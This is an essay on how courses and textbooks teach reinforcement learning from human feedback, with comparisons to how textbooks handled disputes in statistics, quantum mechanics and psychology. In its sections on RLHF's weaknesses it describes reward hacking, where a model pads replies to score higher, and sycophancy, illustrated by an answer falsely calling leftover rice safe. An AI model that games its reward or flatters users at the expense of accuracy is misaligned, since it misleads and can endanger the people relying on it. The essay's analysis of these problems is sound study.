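# How Textbooks and Courses Teach RLHF, and What They Leave Out

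## How textbooks settle a science, and how RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, which they tried on video games and simulated robots. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions, and then ChatGPT. Within a few years, university lectures, textbooks and many free online tutorials covered RLHF.

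RLHF entered textbooks and courses while researchers were still finding faults in it, and the main ones remain unsolved. This makes it a good case for studying canonization, the process by which teaching turns a contested or recent result into the standard thing every newcomer learns. Alignment, in its wide sense, means making an AI system act as people intend, but many courses use the word for the training stage in which RLHF happens. A student could learn that stage and believe that they had learned the answer to the wider problem. Whether students do believe this depends partly on what lecturers and textbook writers include and omit, which historians of science have studied for decades in older fields.

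### What historians say about textbooks

Most later work on the subject responds in some way to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. Kuhn divided the life of a science into long periods of "normal science", when researchers share a paradigm (a body of theory, methods and admired past results) and solve puzzles inside it, and revolutions, when one paradigm replaces another. In chapter 11 he argues that scientists and the public see only steady growth because both get their picture of science from textbooks, which authors write or rewrite after each revolution. These textbooks mention earlier scientists only where their work looks like a contribution to a current problem, so they all seem to have worked on the same questions and added to the same body of knowledge.

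Kuhn gives the example of Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with defining the chemical element in the seventeenth century. Boyle did write something close to the modern definition, but he was paraphrasing a traditional idea to argue that elements do not exist. Newton similarly credited Galileo with discovering that a steady pull of gravity makes the distance a body falls grow with the square of the time, though Galileo had hardly discussed forces at all. Both accounts leave out that the questions changed, as well as the answers. A lecturer could tell the story of RLHF the same way, as a straight line from the simulated robots of 2017 to today's chat assistants, with each method fixing a defect in the one before.

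Kuhn wrote that textbooks have good reasons to be "systematically misleading" about history, because their job is to acquaint students quickly with what the profession now thinks it knows. He had no objection, as pedagogy, to presenting concepts and laws one at a time. Courses that leave out the problems of RLHF can likewise mislead students even if the teachers had sensible reasons for the omission and weren't trying to hide anything.

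Kuhn also thought that a verbal definition carries little scientific content alone, and that students grasp a concept by using it on model problems, which he later called exemplars. In a 1969 postscript, he illustrated this with Newton's second law, *f = ma*. A student can quickly learn to recite the formula, but needs practice to see that a falling stone and a swinging pendulum are both cases of it, and that the symbols need rewriting for each. If Kuhn is right, students will barely notice a difficulty as part of the subject when a textbook mentions it in one sentence and no exercise covers it.

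The Polish-Jewish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck had reached related conclusions in 1935, in a book about syphilis and the blood test for it. Kuhn acknowledged the book in his preface. In a 1933 letter, translated by Engler, Renn and Schemmel in *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache*, Fleck complained that philosophers traced knowledge to sense impressions when most of what people know "stems simply from textbooks". *Ludwik Fleck and the Sociology of Knowledge* (Harwood, 1986) describes his account of how a claim moves from the laboratory to the classroom. Specialists writing in journals are tentative and exploratory, and they often understand the same term differently. Other specialists then circulate the claim, reject parts of it and shift its meaning, sometimes so far that its originators would not recognize it. By the time the claim appears in handbooks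 and review papers, the tone is confident and consensual.

Fleck insisted that a handbook cannot simply compile journal papers, because they contradict each other. The editor has to select and arrange the material, like stones in a mosaic, and the resulting plan guides further research by determining which concepts count as basic, which methods are acceptable, and which people the field forgets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ludwik Fleck* quotes his 1936 claim that a textbook changes an author's "subjective judgment" into "a proven fact". The entry also cites his similar observation about popular science, where phrases such as "it seems that" give way to "it is a fact that".

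That last detail is a reason to be careful with Fleck's categories. Stuckey, Heering and colleagues (2014), in *The Philosophical Works of Ludwik Fleck and Their Potential Meaning for Teaching*, separate the journal and handbook knowledge of experts from textbook knowledge, which introduces novices, and from popular science for everyone else. Creager, Grote and Leong, in *Learning by the book*, connect Fleck's idea of the handbook to the encyclopedic German reference works of his day, such as Beilstein's inventory of organic compounds, which organized the growing output of the journals. Teaching material on RLHF blurs these lines, because the same free online book can serve both beginners and working engineers. Even so, hedges can disappear between a paper and a textbook. A research paper might report that the raters one company hired preferred the new model's answers on a particular set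 of prompts, which a textbook might shorten to "RLHF aligns models with human preferences".

### Kuhn's defence, and what later historians changed

Kuhn was largely defending this way of teaching. He observed that students of history or philosophy read original works and constantly have to judge between competing solutions, while students of physics rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. He called the physicists' training "a narrow and rigid education", probably rivaled only by that of orthodox theologians, but also immensely effective. People who don't have to re-examine first principles can put all their effort into detailed problems, and their firm expectations help them notice when something goes wrong. Kuhn admitted that such training is poor at producing people who find a fresh approach. He thought a field could manage with it as long as somebody,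 usually young or new to the field, eventually proposed an alternative and the community had a generation to change its mind.

The defence carries over to RLHF quite well for an engineer who has to get a training run working. But Kuhn tied the efficiency of normal science to scientists' freedom to choose problems they have good reason to believe they can solve. He noted that engineers and many doctors lack this freedom, because they must take on problems that urgently need a solution whether or not the tools exist. Alignment research looks more like medicine in this respect. Companies have already released the systems, so a generation is a long time to wait for somebody to question the standard method.

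Historians have also questioned whether drill can explain research. Badino and Navarro (2013), in *Pedagogy and Research*, cite the historian Suman Seth's objection that discipline alone cannot produce people who produce new knowledge. They suspect that Kuhn generalized from his own training in theoretical physics. Their main correction to Kuhn is that textbooks can appear during a scientific upheaval and influence its course, as did the early books on quantum physics studied in the volume they introduce. Kuhn had described textbooks as appearing afterward, to present the winning paradigm.

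One of their cases is Otto Sackur's 1913 book on thermodynamics and thermochemistry. Earlier authors had started with the specific heats of gases (the heat needed to warm them by one degree) and then treated solids as an unexplained anomaly. Einstein had used the quantum hypothesis to explain the solids in 1907. Sackur began with solids, which made a marginal puzzle the foundation of the subject, and a student who learned from him would start with his research agenda. Arnold Sommerfeld did something similar on a larger scale with *Atombau und Spektrallinien*, which grew out of his lectures. The public was eager for a synthesis of quantum physics, and his book gave them one centred on atomic models, his speciality.

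Work of this kind has grown quickly. David Kaiser's collection *Pedagogy and the Practice of Science* (2005) starts from the idea that "scientists are not born, they are made". It includes Karl Hall's study of how Landau and Lifshitz's *Course of Theoretical Physics* shaped the style of physics in the Soviet Union. In 2012 the history journal *Isis* published a group of essays, edited by Marga Vicedo, that argued against treating textbooks as mere storehouses of finished knowledge. Badino and Navarro also follow Kaiser in saying that textbooks have no fixed form, and they count a book as a textbook if people used it to teach, whatever its author intended. By that test, lecture slides and tutorials belong in the same study as printed books.

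Two further objections limit what anyone should expect from Kuhn. Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, accepts that scientists invent smooth histories for themselves but argues that they also invent breaks. Lavoisier announced his own revolution in chemistry, and Max Planck created the category of "classical" physics by defining it as what his work departed from. An RLHF course could make the same mistake by presenting 2022 as the year everything changed. Matthews (2022) is harsher, arguing in *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* that educators embraced Kuhn without appraising him and took over two basic errors: a form of idealism about what exists, and the claim that rival paradigms are incommensurable, with no common measure between them. The observations about textbooks can hold without either doctrine, because anyone can check them against original texts such as Boyle's.

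### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this. RLHF, in the form that InstructGPT made standard, is a three-step method of post-training.

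Suppose a user types, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. It's fine if I fry it well, right?" Answer A says no, because bacteria in rice can survive cooking and produce a toxin that frying does not destroy, so the user should throw the rice away. Answer B says yes, because a hot pan kills the bacteria, and day-old rice makes the best fried rice anyway. Answer A is right, but Answer B is friendlier and is what the user hoped to hear.

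The recipe starts with instruction tuning. People write good answers to thousands of prompts, and developers train the model to predict those answers word by word. The model now answers the rice question with something that looks like advice. But writing good answers is slow and expensive, and each example gives the model one acceptable answer without indicating how much worse another would be.

Next, the tuned model produces two or more answers to each prompt, and human raters say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. It is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer changed to output a number. The standard training method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Because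 only the gap matters, the raters' choices don't determine what a score of 2 means on its own. Developers want a reward model because it can score answers that no person has read.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and score. Developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big]
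$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is a prompt, from a collection of prompts *D*, and *y* is a complete answer to it.
- π<sub>θ</sub> is the language model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. θ stands for its adjustable numbers, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*.
- *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. Its own numbers, φ, stay fixed during this step.
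- π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after instruction tuning.
- 𝔼 means an average over prompts and, in the reward term, over the answers the model gives to them.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)).
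- β is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets how much a given distance from the reference model costs.

The reward term pulls the model towards high scores. The KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, where the reward model has seen similar answers and its scores are more reliable. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer that scores 2.0 has become eight times as likely as it was under the reference model. Its share of the penalty is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.2, which leaves 1.8. Suppose also that a strange string of text scores 3.0, but the trained model produces it 500 million times as often as the reference model would. Its share of the penalty is about 2.0, which leaves 1.0, so the sensible answer ends up with the higher total despite its lower score.

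The score is given only when the answer is complete, and picking words is a series of discrete choices, so developers cannot trace the score back through the text as they would an ordinary training error. Instead, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm, which at first was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the choices in that answer more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

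In theory, the objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(*r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This makes the effect of a wrong score easy to calculate. Suppose the raters liked the friendly tone of answer B, and the reward model came to score it half a point above answer A. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would raise the odds of B against A by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

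No term in the formula represents whether the rice is safe to eat. Information about good answers enters training only through *r*<sub>φ</sub>, an estimate of what certain raters preferred, and through the starting model. Three of RLHF's documented weaknesses result from this. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure, as when a model pads every reply because longer answers score higher. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, as answer B does. Rater disagreement is different people preferring different answers to the same prompt, through error or differing values. One rater may not know about the toxin, while another knows and thinks adults can take their own risks with leftovers. The reward model has to give each answer a single number even when raters disagree.

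### Four questions for a teaching text

A lecture or book can deal with any of these weaknesses more or less thoroughly, and "mentions it" or "leaves it out" is too crude a record. Four questions give a finer one:

1. Does the text name the weakness?
2. Does it explain the mechanism?
3. Does it give students practice with the weakness in an exercise?
4. Does it present the weakness as unsolved?

A lecturer can name sycophancy in one sentence on a closing slide of caveats. To explain how RLHF can produce it, the lecturer has to show that raters sometimes prefer agreement, that the reward model learns this preference along with the others, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies it. The question about exercises comes from Kuhn's account of exemplars, the model problems that students work through to learn a field. If he is right, an assignment in which students train a reward model and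 watch the score rise teaches them that a rising score is success. With little extra code, an assignment can have the score rise while the answers get worse, which teaches students that a higher score doesn't always mean better answers.

The question about unsolved problems is based on Fleck's contrast between journals and handbooks. Even a single verb can show whether a problem is being presented as solved. An author who writes that the KL penalty "prevents" reward hacking gives students the impression that it is. Students would learn that the problem is still open if the author wrote instead that the penalty limits how far a model can exploit errors in the reward model, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to rule out such exploitation.

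## What textbooks did with open disputes in statistics, physics and psychology

Researchers have examined textbooks in older fields with similar questions in mind. In statistics, physics and psychology, experts disagreed about something basic, but most students learned from books that gave little sign of the disagreement. The evidence on what students learned is much better for statistics than for the other two fields.

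### Two theories of statistics, taught as one

Psychology students usually learn to finish an experiment with a significance test. They assume the treatment did nothing (the null hypothesis) and calculate a *p*-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis were true. If *p* is below 0.05, they call the result significant and take it as support for their own idea.

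In *Mindless statistics* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this routine the "null ritual". He argues that no statistician ever proposed it, and that textbook writers in psychology and education assembled it from two contradictory theories. One came from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, and the other from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who criticized Fisher's approach as inadequate.

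To illustrate the conflict, suppose a drinks company wants to hire a taster who can tell its cola from a rival's. An applicant tastes 20 unlabelled cups and gets 17 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 0.13% of the time. Fisher, in his later writings, would have had the company report that figure, *p* = 0.0013, as a measure of the evidence against guessing. With 16 right, *p* would be 0.006 and the evidence would be weaker. Fisher needed no second hypothesis about how good a real taster is, and he did not think a scientist should finish with a yes or a no.

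In Neyman and Pearson's approach, the company does most of its thinking before the tasting. It describes the person it wants, such as a taster who is right 80% of the time, and weighs the harm of hiring a guesser against the harm of turning away a good taster. If it decides to hire anyone who gets 15 or more right, a guesser will get the job about 2% of the time and a good taster will miss out about 20% of the time. These error rates are properties of the rule, so they are the same whether an applicant gets 15 right or 17. When the company hires an applicant, it acts as if the applicant can taste the difference, but it doesn't have to believe so.

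Fisher would report 0.0013, which describes this result, while Neyman and Pearson would report 2%, which describes the procedure. A researcher following the null ritual states only the null hypothesis, as Fisher did, and makes a yes-or-no decision, as Neyman and Pearson did. The researcher then rounds the *p*-value up to the next conventional threshold and reports "*p* < 0.01", which is neither of the two numbers.

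Gigerenzer supports his claim about the books mainly with quotations. He finds that they present the method without names, simply as statistics, and that when they do mention Fisher or Pearson, it is usually for something minor, such as permission to reprint a table. Many books also teach statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect, which makes sense only in Neyman and Pearson's theory. But they tend to leave power out once the worked examples start. J. P. Guilford's 1942 textbook, one of the first to bring the method to psychologists, led readers to think that a test shows whether a hypothesis is "probably correct" or "probably wrong". In his 1975 book, Jum Nunnally explained a 5% result in eight ways within three pages and told readers that they all meant the same thing. One of the eight was "the probability that an observed difference is real", which a *p*-value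 does not measure.

The reasons the dispute vanished are harder to document, but Gigerenzer reports one anecdote. A well-known textbook author had included a chapter on Bayesian statistics, a third approach that does assign probabilities to hypotheses, and a sentence acknowledging that Neyman and Pearson had come after Fisher. Later editions contained neither. The author blamed fellow researchers who cared only about publishing, a university that based promotions on the number of papers, and a publisher who wanted a cookbook with one recipe. He then admitted to being a Bayesian "deep in my heart". The account comes from one unnamed person and is retold by a critic, but if it is accurate, the author knew about the dispute when he removed it.

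### What students and their teachers believed about *p*-values

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, described an experiment with a result of *p* = 0.01 to students and staff in the psychology departments of six German universities, and asked them to mark six statements about it as true or false. They warned participants that all six might be false, and all six were. Two of the statements treated the result as absolute proof or disproof. Three treated it as giving the probability that a hypothesis was true or that a decision was wrong. The last was that 99% of repeat experiments would also be significant. Every student had passed at least one course that covered significance testing.

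| Group | Number of people | Accepted at least one false statement | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 44 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Professors and lecturers not teaching statistics | 39 | 90% | 2.0 |
| Statistics teachers | 30 | 80% | 1.9 |

About 70% of each group mistakenly believed that the *p*-value was the probability of being wrong if they rejected the null hypothesis. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the cola company's applicants is a good taster and the rest guess. Guessers rarely get 17 or more right, but there are so many of them that they would make up about three quarters of the people who did. The company would usually be wrong to conclude that such an applicant could taste the difference, despite a *p*-value of 0.0013.

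Of the people who taught statistics, 37% believed the false claim about repeat experiments. Gigerenzer writes that students had inherited their illusions from their teachers. He also cites a study in which Falk and Greenbaum gave Israeli students the option "none of the statements is correct" and had them read a classic article warning about these mistakes. Even then, 87% chose at least one false statement, which suggests that a paragraph of caveats may not be enough.

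The survey had only 113 participants and no comparison group that had learned from a book explaining the dispute, so it cannot show that the textbooks caused the errors. People confuse the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data in many settings, even when they have never read a statistics book. The most popular statement is also easy to mistake for Neyman and Pearson's error rate, which is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Some of the 70% may have read it that way, but the groups accepted around two statements each on average, so this misreading can't explain all the errors. Gigerenzer may also have picked unusually bad examples to quote, but a 2019 count by Cassidy and colleagues makes this less likely. According to a summary by the philosopher Nick Byrd, they found that most psychology textbooks, instructors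 and students misinterpret statistical significance.

Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) also disputes the history, arguing that what psychologists learn "isn't a hybrid at all" but pure Fisher, because Neyman and Pearson's framework never caught on. Gigerenzer's own account partly supports this. He reports that Fisher's 1935 book called 5% a usual and convenient standard and had experimenters ignore results that missed it, which is close to what students learn today. Fisher rejected the fixed threshold only later. But even if the method is early Fisher, the textbooks left out both his change of mind and his opponents, so students knew no more about the dispute than they would have if Gigerenzer were right.

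Gigerenzer wants textbooks to offer a toolbox of methods from Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and the Bayesians. *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, replies that each school has several methods and rival interpretations. It also argues that the usual picture of Neyman and Pearson's methods, as suited to factory inspection but not to scientific inference, is a caricature. So a textbook author who decides to teach the controversy still has to choose a version of it, and may choose an inaccurate one.

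Textbooks were probably not the only thing keeping the ritual going. When Geoffrey Loftus became editor of the journal *Memory and Cognition*, he asked authors to show their data in figures with error bars instead of routinely calculating *p*-values. The share of articles relying on the ritual alone fell from 53% under the previous editor to 32% under Loftus, then rose to 55% by 2000 under his successor. Loftus found that many researchers refused. Many also did not know how to calculate confidence intervals, and he estimated that he had to calculate about 100 for them himself.

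### How American physics courses dropped the meaning of quantum mechanics

Physicists have disagreed about what the calculations in quantum mechanics mean, though they never disagreed about how to do them the way statisticians disagreed about testing. The theory describes a particle with a wave function, written ψ, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement, but any actual measurement gives only one result. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about how the range of possibilities becomes a single outcome, and about whether ψ describes something real or only what an observer can expect to see.

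In *Quantum Legacies* (2020), the MIT historian David Kaiser uses lecture notes, exams, textbooks and book reviews to show that American students before the Second World War heard a good deal about how to interpret quantum mechanics. J. Robert Oppenheimer gave nearly 20% of his 1939 Berkeley lecture notes to the subject. Caltech students kept shared notebooks of the questions they were asked in oral exams, which in the 1930s included what ψ means physically and how observation differs in quantum and classical mechanics. By 1953 a Caltech student was complaining that the time he had spent on "paradoxes and queer logical points was of no use in the exam". Others advised their successors to memorize answers to the standard calculations. Written exams at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and MIT also shifted from interpretation toward standard calculations.

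Enrolments had risen sharply in the meantime. In his lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020), Kaiser compared graduate courses in quantum mechanics at different American universities in the mid-1950s. The courses he classed as philosophical averaged 12.7 students and devoted 12.8% of their material to interpretation, while those he classed as pragmatic averaged 39.3 students and devoted 2.6%.

Textbooks followed the same trend. Two of Oppenheimer's former students wrote well-received ones soon after the war. Leonard Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, on page 21 of his, while David Bohm got to it on page 191, after chapters on the conceptual puzzles. Schiff's book had excellent homework problems, went through three editions and became the standard. Kaiser and his assistants copied all 6,261 homework problems, counting duplicates, from the 33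 quantum mechanics textbooks that American physicists published for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% asked for a description in words rather than a calculation.

Questions that called for written answers became more common again when physics enrolments collapsed around 1970. In 1972, 40% of the problems on Stanford's graduate exam included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. More than half of the problems in a 1976 textbook by three Rice University physicists were of this kind.

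Kaiser also tested other explanations. Physicists hadn't solved the puzzles, which remained a research subject outside the United States. Wartime weapons work hadn't turned every physicist into a pragmatist either. Lothar Nordheim, who had directed a physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, still spent his first lecture at Duke in 1950 telling a dozen students how badly quantum mechanics damaged the idea of causality. Kaiser found no link between a department's style of teaching and the jobs its students took. Enrolments also surged in Britain, and textbooks there resembled the American ones. In France and West Germany, where enrolments did not surge, authors kept writing long chapters about interpretation.

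The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on surviving lecture notes from fairly few courses. Kaiser had to estimate many class sizes from the number of doctorates each department awarded four or five years later, though the estimates matched the real figures wherever he could check. The fates of the two textbooks are weaker evidence, because Bohm's might have struggled even in small classes after he refused to name names to a congressional committee, lost his post at Princeton and left the country.

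The count of homework problems doesn't exactly measure attention to the dispute. One discussion question that Kaiser quotes from the 1970s revival, "Does a blackbody always appear black?", requires an answer in words but only checks whether students know what a technical term means. The true share of problems about the meaning of the theory was presumably lower than 10%. Class size also cannot fully explain why courses neglect interpretation, since Baily and Finkelstein (2014) report in *Teaching Quantum Interpretations* that many instructors of introductory courses still avoid emphasizing it four decades after the crash, perhaps because they teach the way their own teachers did.

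Kaiser has no measure of what students understood, and he denies that the postwar courses were a "dumbing down". Schiff's later editions contained problems for beginning graduate students that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Physicists still argue about whether those students needed the philosophy to use the theory well. In 2006, three education researchers separated working knowledge of quantum mechanics from its foundations. Norsen (2007), in *Approaches for improving students’ understanding of quantum mechanics*, objected that the two are not so distinct, because students without a physical picture fall back on hunting for formulas. Griffiths (2007), in a letter under the same title, added that teachers who do not understand a topic pass on their own misconceptions.

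The effect on research is a little clearer. Richard Feynman was wrong when he told his graduate class that questions of interpretation "are not necessary for the further development of physics". In the early 1950s Berkeley let a young theorist go partly because his work on the foundations of quantum field theory did not supply suitable thesis topics for more than 200 graduate students. But MIT News' *How growth of the scientific enterprise influenced a century of quantum physics* attributes some of the key advances on entanglement, the linking of distant particles that had troubled Schrödinger, to marginal physicists in the 1970s who were free to work on neglected questions. One pioneer, John Clauser, met resistance from colleagues who did not think the subject was part of science, and he shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for his work on it.

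### The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology

The dispute over Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment is about what a single study showed. In 1971 Zimbardo had 24 college students act as guards and prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford basement. Some guards became abusive within days, and Zimbardo stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. He concluded that a bad situation can make ordinary people do terrible things.

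The psychologist Erich Fromm pointed out in 1973 that only about a third of the guards had behaved sadistically, which suggested to him that situations do not transform people so easily. Others argued that people who volunteer for a study of prison life may differ from other people. The most damaging objection concerns demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to see. Zimbardo, who was also the prison's superintendent, gave the guards an orientation that seems to have shown them how to behave. In *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Bartels, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave some participants an orientation with the suggestive language and others only the basic facts. The first group gave more hostile and oppressive responses.

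Richard Griggs, a psychologist at the University of Florida, examined 13 current textbooks to see how much of this criticism had reached students (*Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks*, 2014). Eleven discussed the experiment. Six of those mentioned criticism, but Griggs called their coverage of it "very minimal". The other five mentioned none, four decades after Fromm's critique. Bartels separately searched 14 books for specific problems, such as the guards' orientation and the choice of volunteers, and also found minimal coverage (*The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks*, 2015).

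Dolan (2014), in *Intro to psychology textbooks gloss over criticisms of Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment*, reports several reasons Griggs considered for the missing criticism. Textbook authors cover hundreds of topics and revise about every three years, so they may not know the full extent of the criticism, but Griggs thought ignorance unlikely because critics had published so much in prominent journals. Authors might also lack space or find Zimbardo's replies convincing. Lack of space does not fit the similar case of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which he told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger. Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram’s obedience experiments*, found no recent criticism in current social psychology textbooks, although authors had been giving Milgram more pages over time, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological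 Society's magazine.

Lecturers may be part of the reason textbooks include Zimbardo's prison experiment. MetaFilter's *Why Zimbardo’s Prison Experiment Isn’t in My Textbook* quotes Peter Gray, a textbook author who left it out because he thought its results had a trivial explanation. Professors who taught from his book often asked why he didn't include it, as everybody else did.

Later textbooks improved somewhat, but unevenly. Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson rated 16 introductory textbooks from 2018 and 18 from 2023 on eleven topics that psychology professors had named as badly covered, including the prison experiment. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) reports that coverage became more accurate on video game violence and the murder of Kitty Genovese, where the story of 38 passive witnesses is largely a myth, but got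 worse on corporal punishment and brain plasticity. Many of the newer books dropped the troublesome topics. Brown and Ferguson's abstract, reprinted in Stewart-Williams's *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, concludes that errors "remained common even after this issue had been clearly identified". Some newer teaching material covers the prison experiment better. Lumen Learning's *The Stanford Prison Experiment* tells students that nobody has successfully replicated the results, and FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment* notes that the researchers may have coached the guards and that some prisoners admitted exaggerating their distress.

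These audits have problems. Griggs's headline figure depends on whether a book mentions any criticism, so one weak sentence is enough for a book to pass. Brown and Ferguson relied on the judgement of two raters. Their four-point scale runs from omitting a topic to covering it without bias, so a book's score can change even if nothing it prints becomes more accurate. None of these studies tested students, who might have heard the criticisms from a lecturer.

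The motive is also in dispute. Bartels (2023) argued that psychologists' left-wing leanings explain what textbooks get wrong. Prager, Altenmüller and Zein (2023), in *Simplification is Not Indoctrination*, replied that psychologists may well lean left and textbooks may well misrepresent classic studies, but that the two are unrelated. The same caution applies to any study of omissions, because finding that a book leaves something out does not show why its author did so.

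### Features to check in other fields

In all three fields, textbooks kept what students and teachers could readily use. A *p*-value provides a verdict on every experiment, instructors can mark answers to Schiff's problems, and the prison experiment makes a memorable story. At least some of the textbook authors knew what they were leaving out. Schiff had worked with Oppenheimer, and the unnamed author of the statistics book was a Bayesian.

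If Kaiser's explanation applies to RLHF courses, large courses with automatic marking should spend a smaller share of lecture time on unsolved problems. A researcher could test this by comparing courses from the same year, recording how many students each has, who or what marks the work, and how much of the lecture time goes to unsolved problems. Class size might not explain a difference, though, because small seminars may attract students who want to discuss those problems.

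Gigerenzer's complaint about anonymity is easy to check, but it needs adapting for machine learning. Lecturers in the field usually put names and dates on their slides, so few methods will appear anonymous. Recording whether a text names a method's critics as well as its inventors would be more informative.

Exercises probably matter most. Falk and Greenbaum's students read a warning about the mistakes they then made, which fits Kuhn's view that people learn a concept by working problems with it. Kaiser's division of exercises into calculations and answers in words is a reasonable start, but the blackbody question shows how a discussion exercise can miss the dispute entirely. A stricter count would include only exercises in which students encounter the unsolved problem themselves.

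Textbook coverage of the prison experiment suggests that none of these features is enough on its own. The textbooks left critics out even though they named their authors on the cover, credited Zimbardo by name, and had no homework problems that required leaving the criticism out. Their later editions also show that a book can remove its errors by dropping the topic. A count of mistakes in RLHF courses would therefore have to record omissions separately, because otherwise a course could score better by covering less.

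## What researchers had found wrong with RLHF

A course could only cover what researchers already knew, so the dates of their findings matter. The companies that built the first RLHF assistants published figures on rater disagreement in the spring of 2022, and a careful measurement of over-optimization followed that October. Detailed evidence on whether raters reward sycophancy came a year later, so its absence is understandable in a 2022 lecture but harder to excuse in a 2025 one. The studies from before 2025 used models that developers have since replaced, so their percentages are out of date, but the problems were still unsolved in late 2026.

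### Raters who disagree

In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that two raters preferred the same answer about 73% of the time among the people whose choices went into training, and about 77% of the time in a separate group. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between its researchers and its crowdworkers. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because the company had selected raters for agreeing with its researchers, a practice that Casper, Davies and colleagues point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

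An agreement rate does not show why raters disagree. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and each rater has an 84% chance of spotting it. Two raters will then agree about 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if all raters agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest because those depend on a value judgment, such as whether adults may take their own risks with leftover rice. A company can fix mistakes by using more raters or more careful ones, but extra care won't settle a disagreement over values, and the scores will then depend on whom the company happened to hire.

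Casper and colleagues write that standard RLHF treats all disagreement as noise, so the majority wins. They also cite a proof that comparisons alone cannot reveal a mixture of reward functions. A company that wants to know whether its raters hold different values therefore needs more information, such as who made each choice.

Later studies give mixed evidence on whether annotators' disagreement is mostly error. *HREF* (2024), a study of how to evaluate instruction-following, used only annotators with a university degree who got at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. They still agreed only about 67% of the time, so screening out careless people does not remove most of the disagreement. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers from AI assistants. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was just 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0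 is what chance would produce. But when the workers and an AI judge differed, the researchers tended to side with the AI in the cases they reviewed. They suspected that the workers had lacked time or knowledge, which would mean that much of this disagreement was error.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human preferences on conversations in which the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote between two models' answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values with annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer led by about 2 points. The prompts and instructions also differed, so differences between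 the people may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a developer can get quite different "human preferences" depending on whom it asks and how.

Researchers have proposed methods that model each rater separately, several of them before 2023, but standard RLHF does not do so.

### Over-optimization

Even if every rater agreed, the reward model would be an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimization means continuing to train after higher scores no longer mean a better model. By 2022, researchers had often seen this but rarely measured it, because that would have required people to judge huge numbers of answers at every stage of training.

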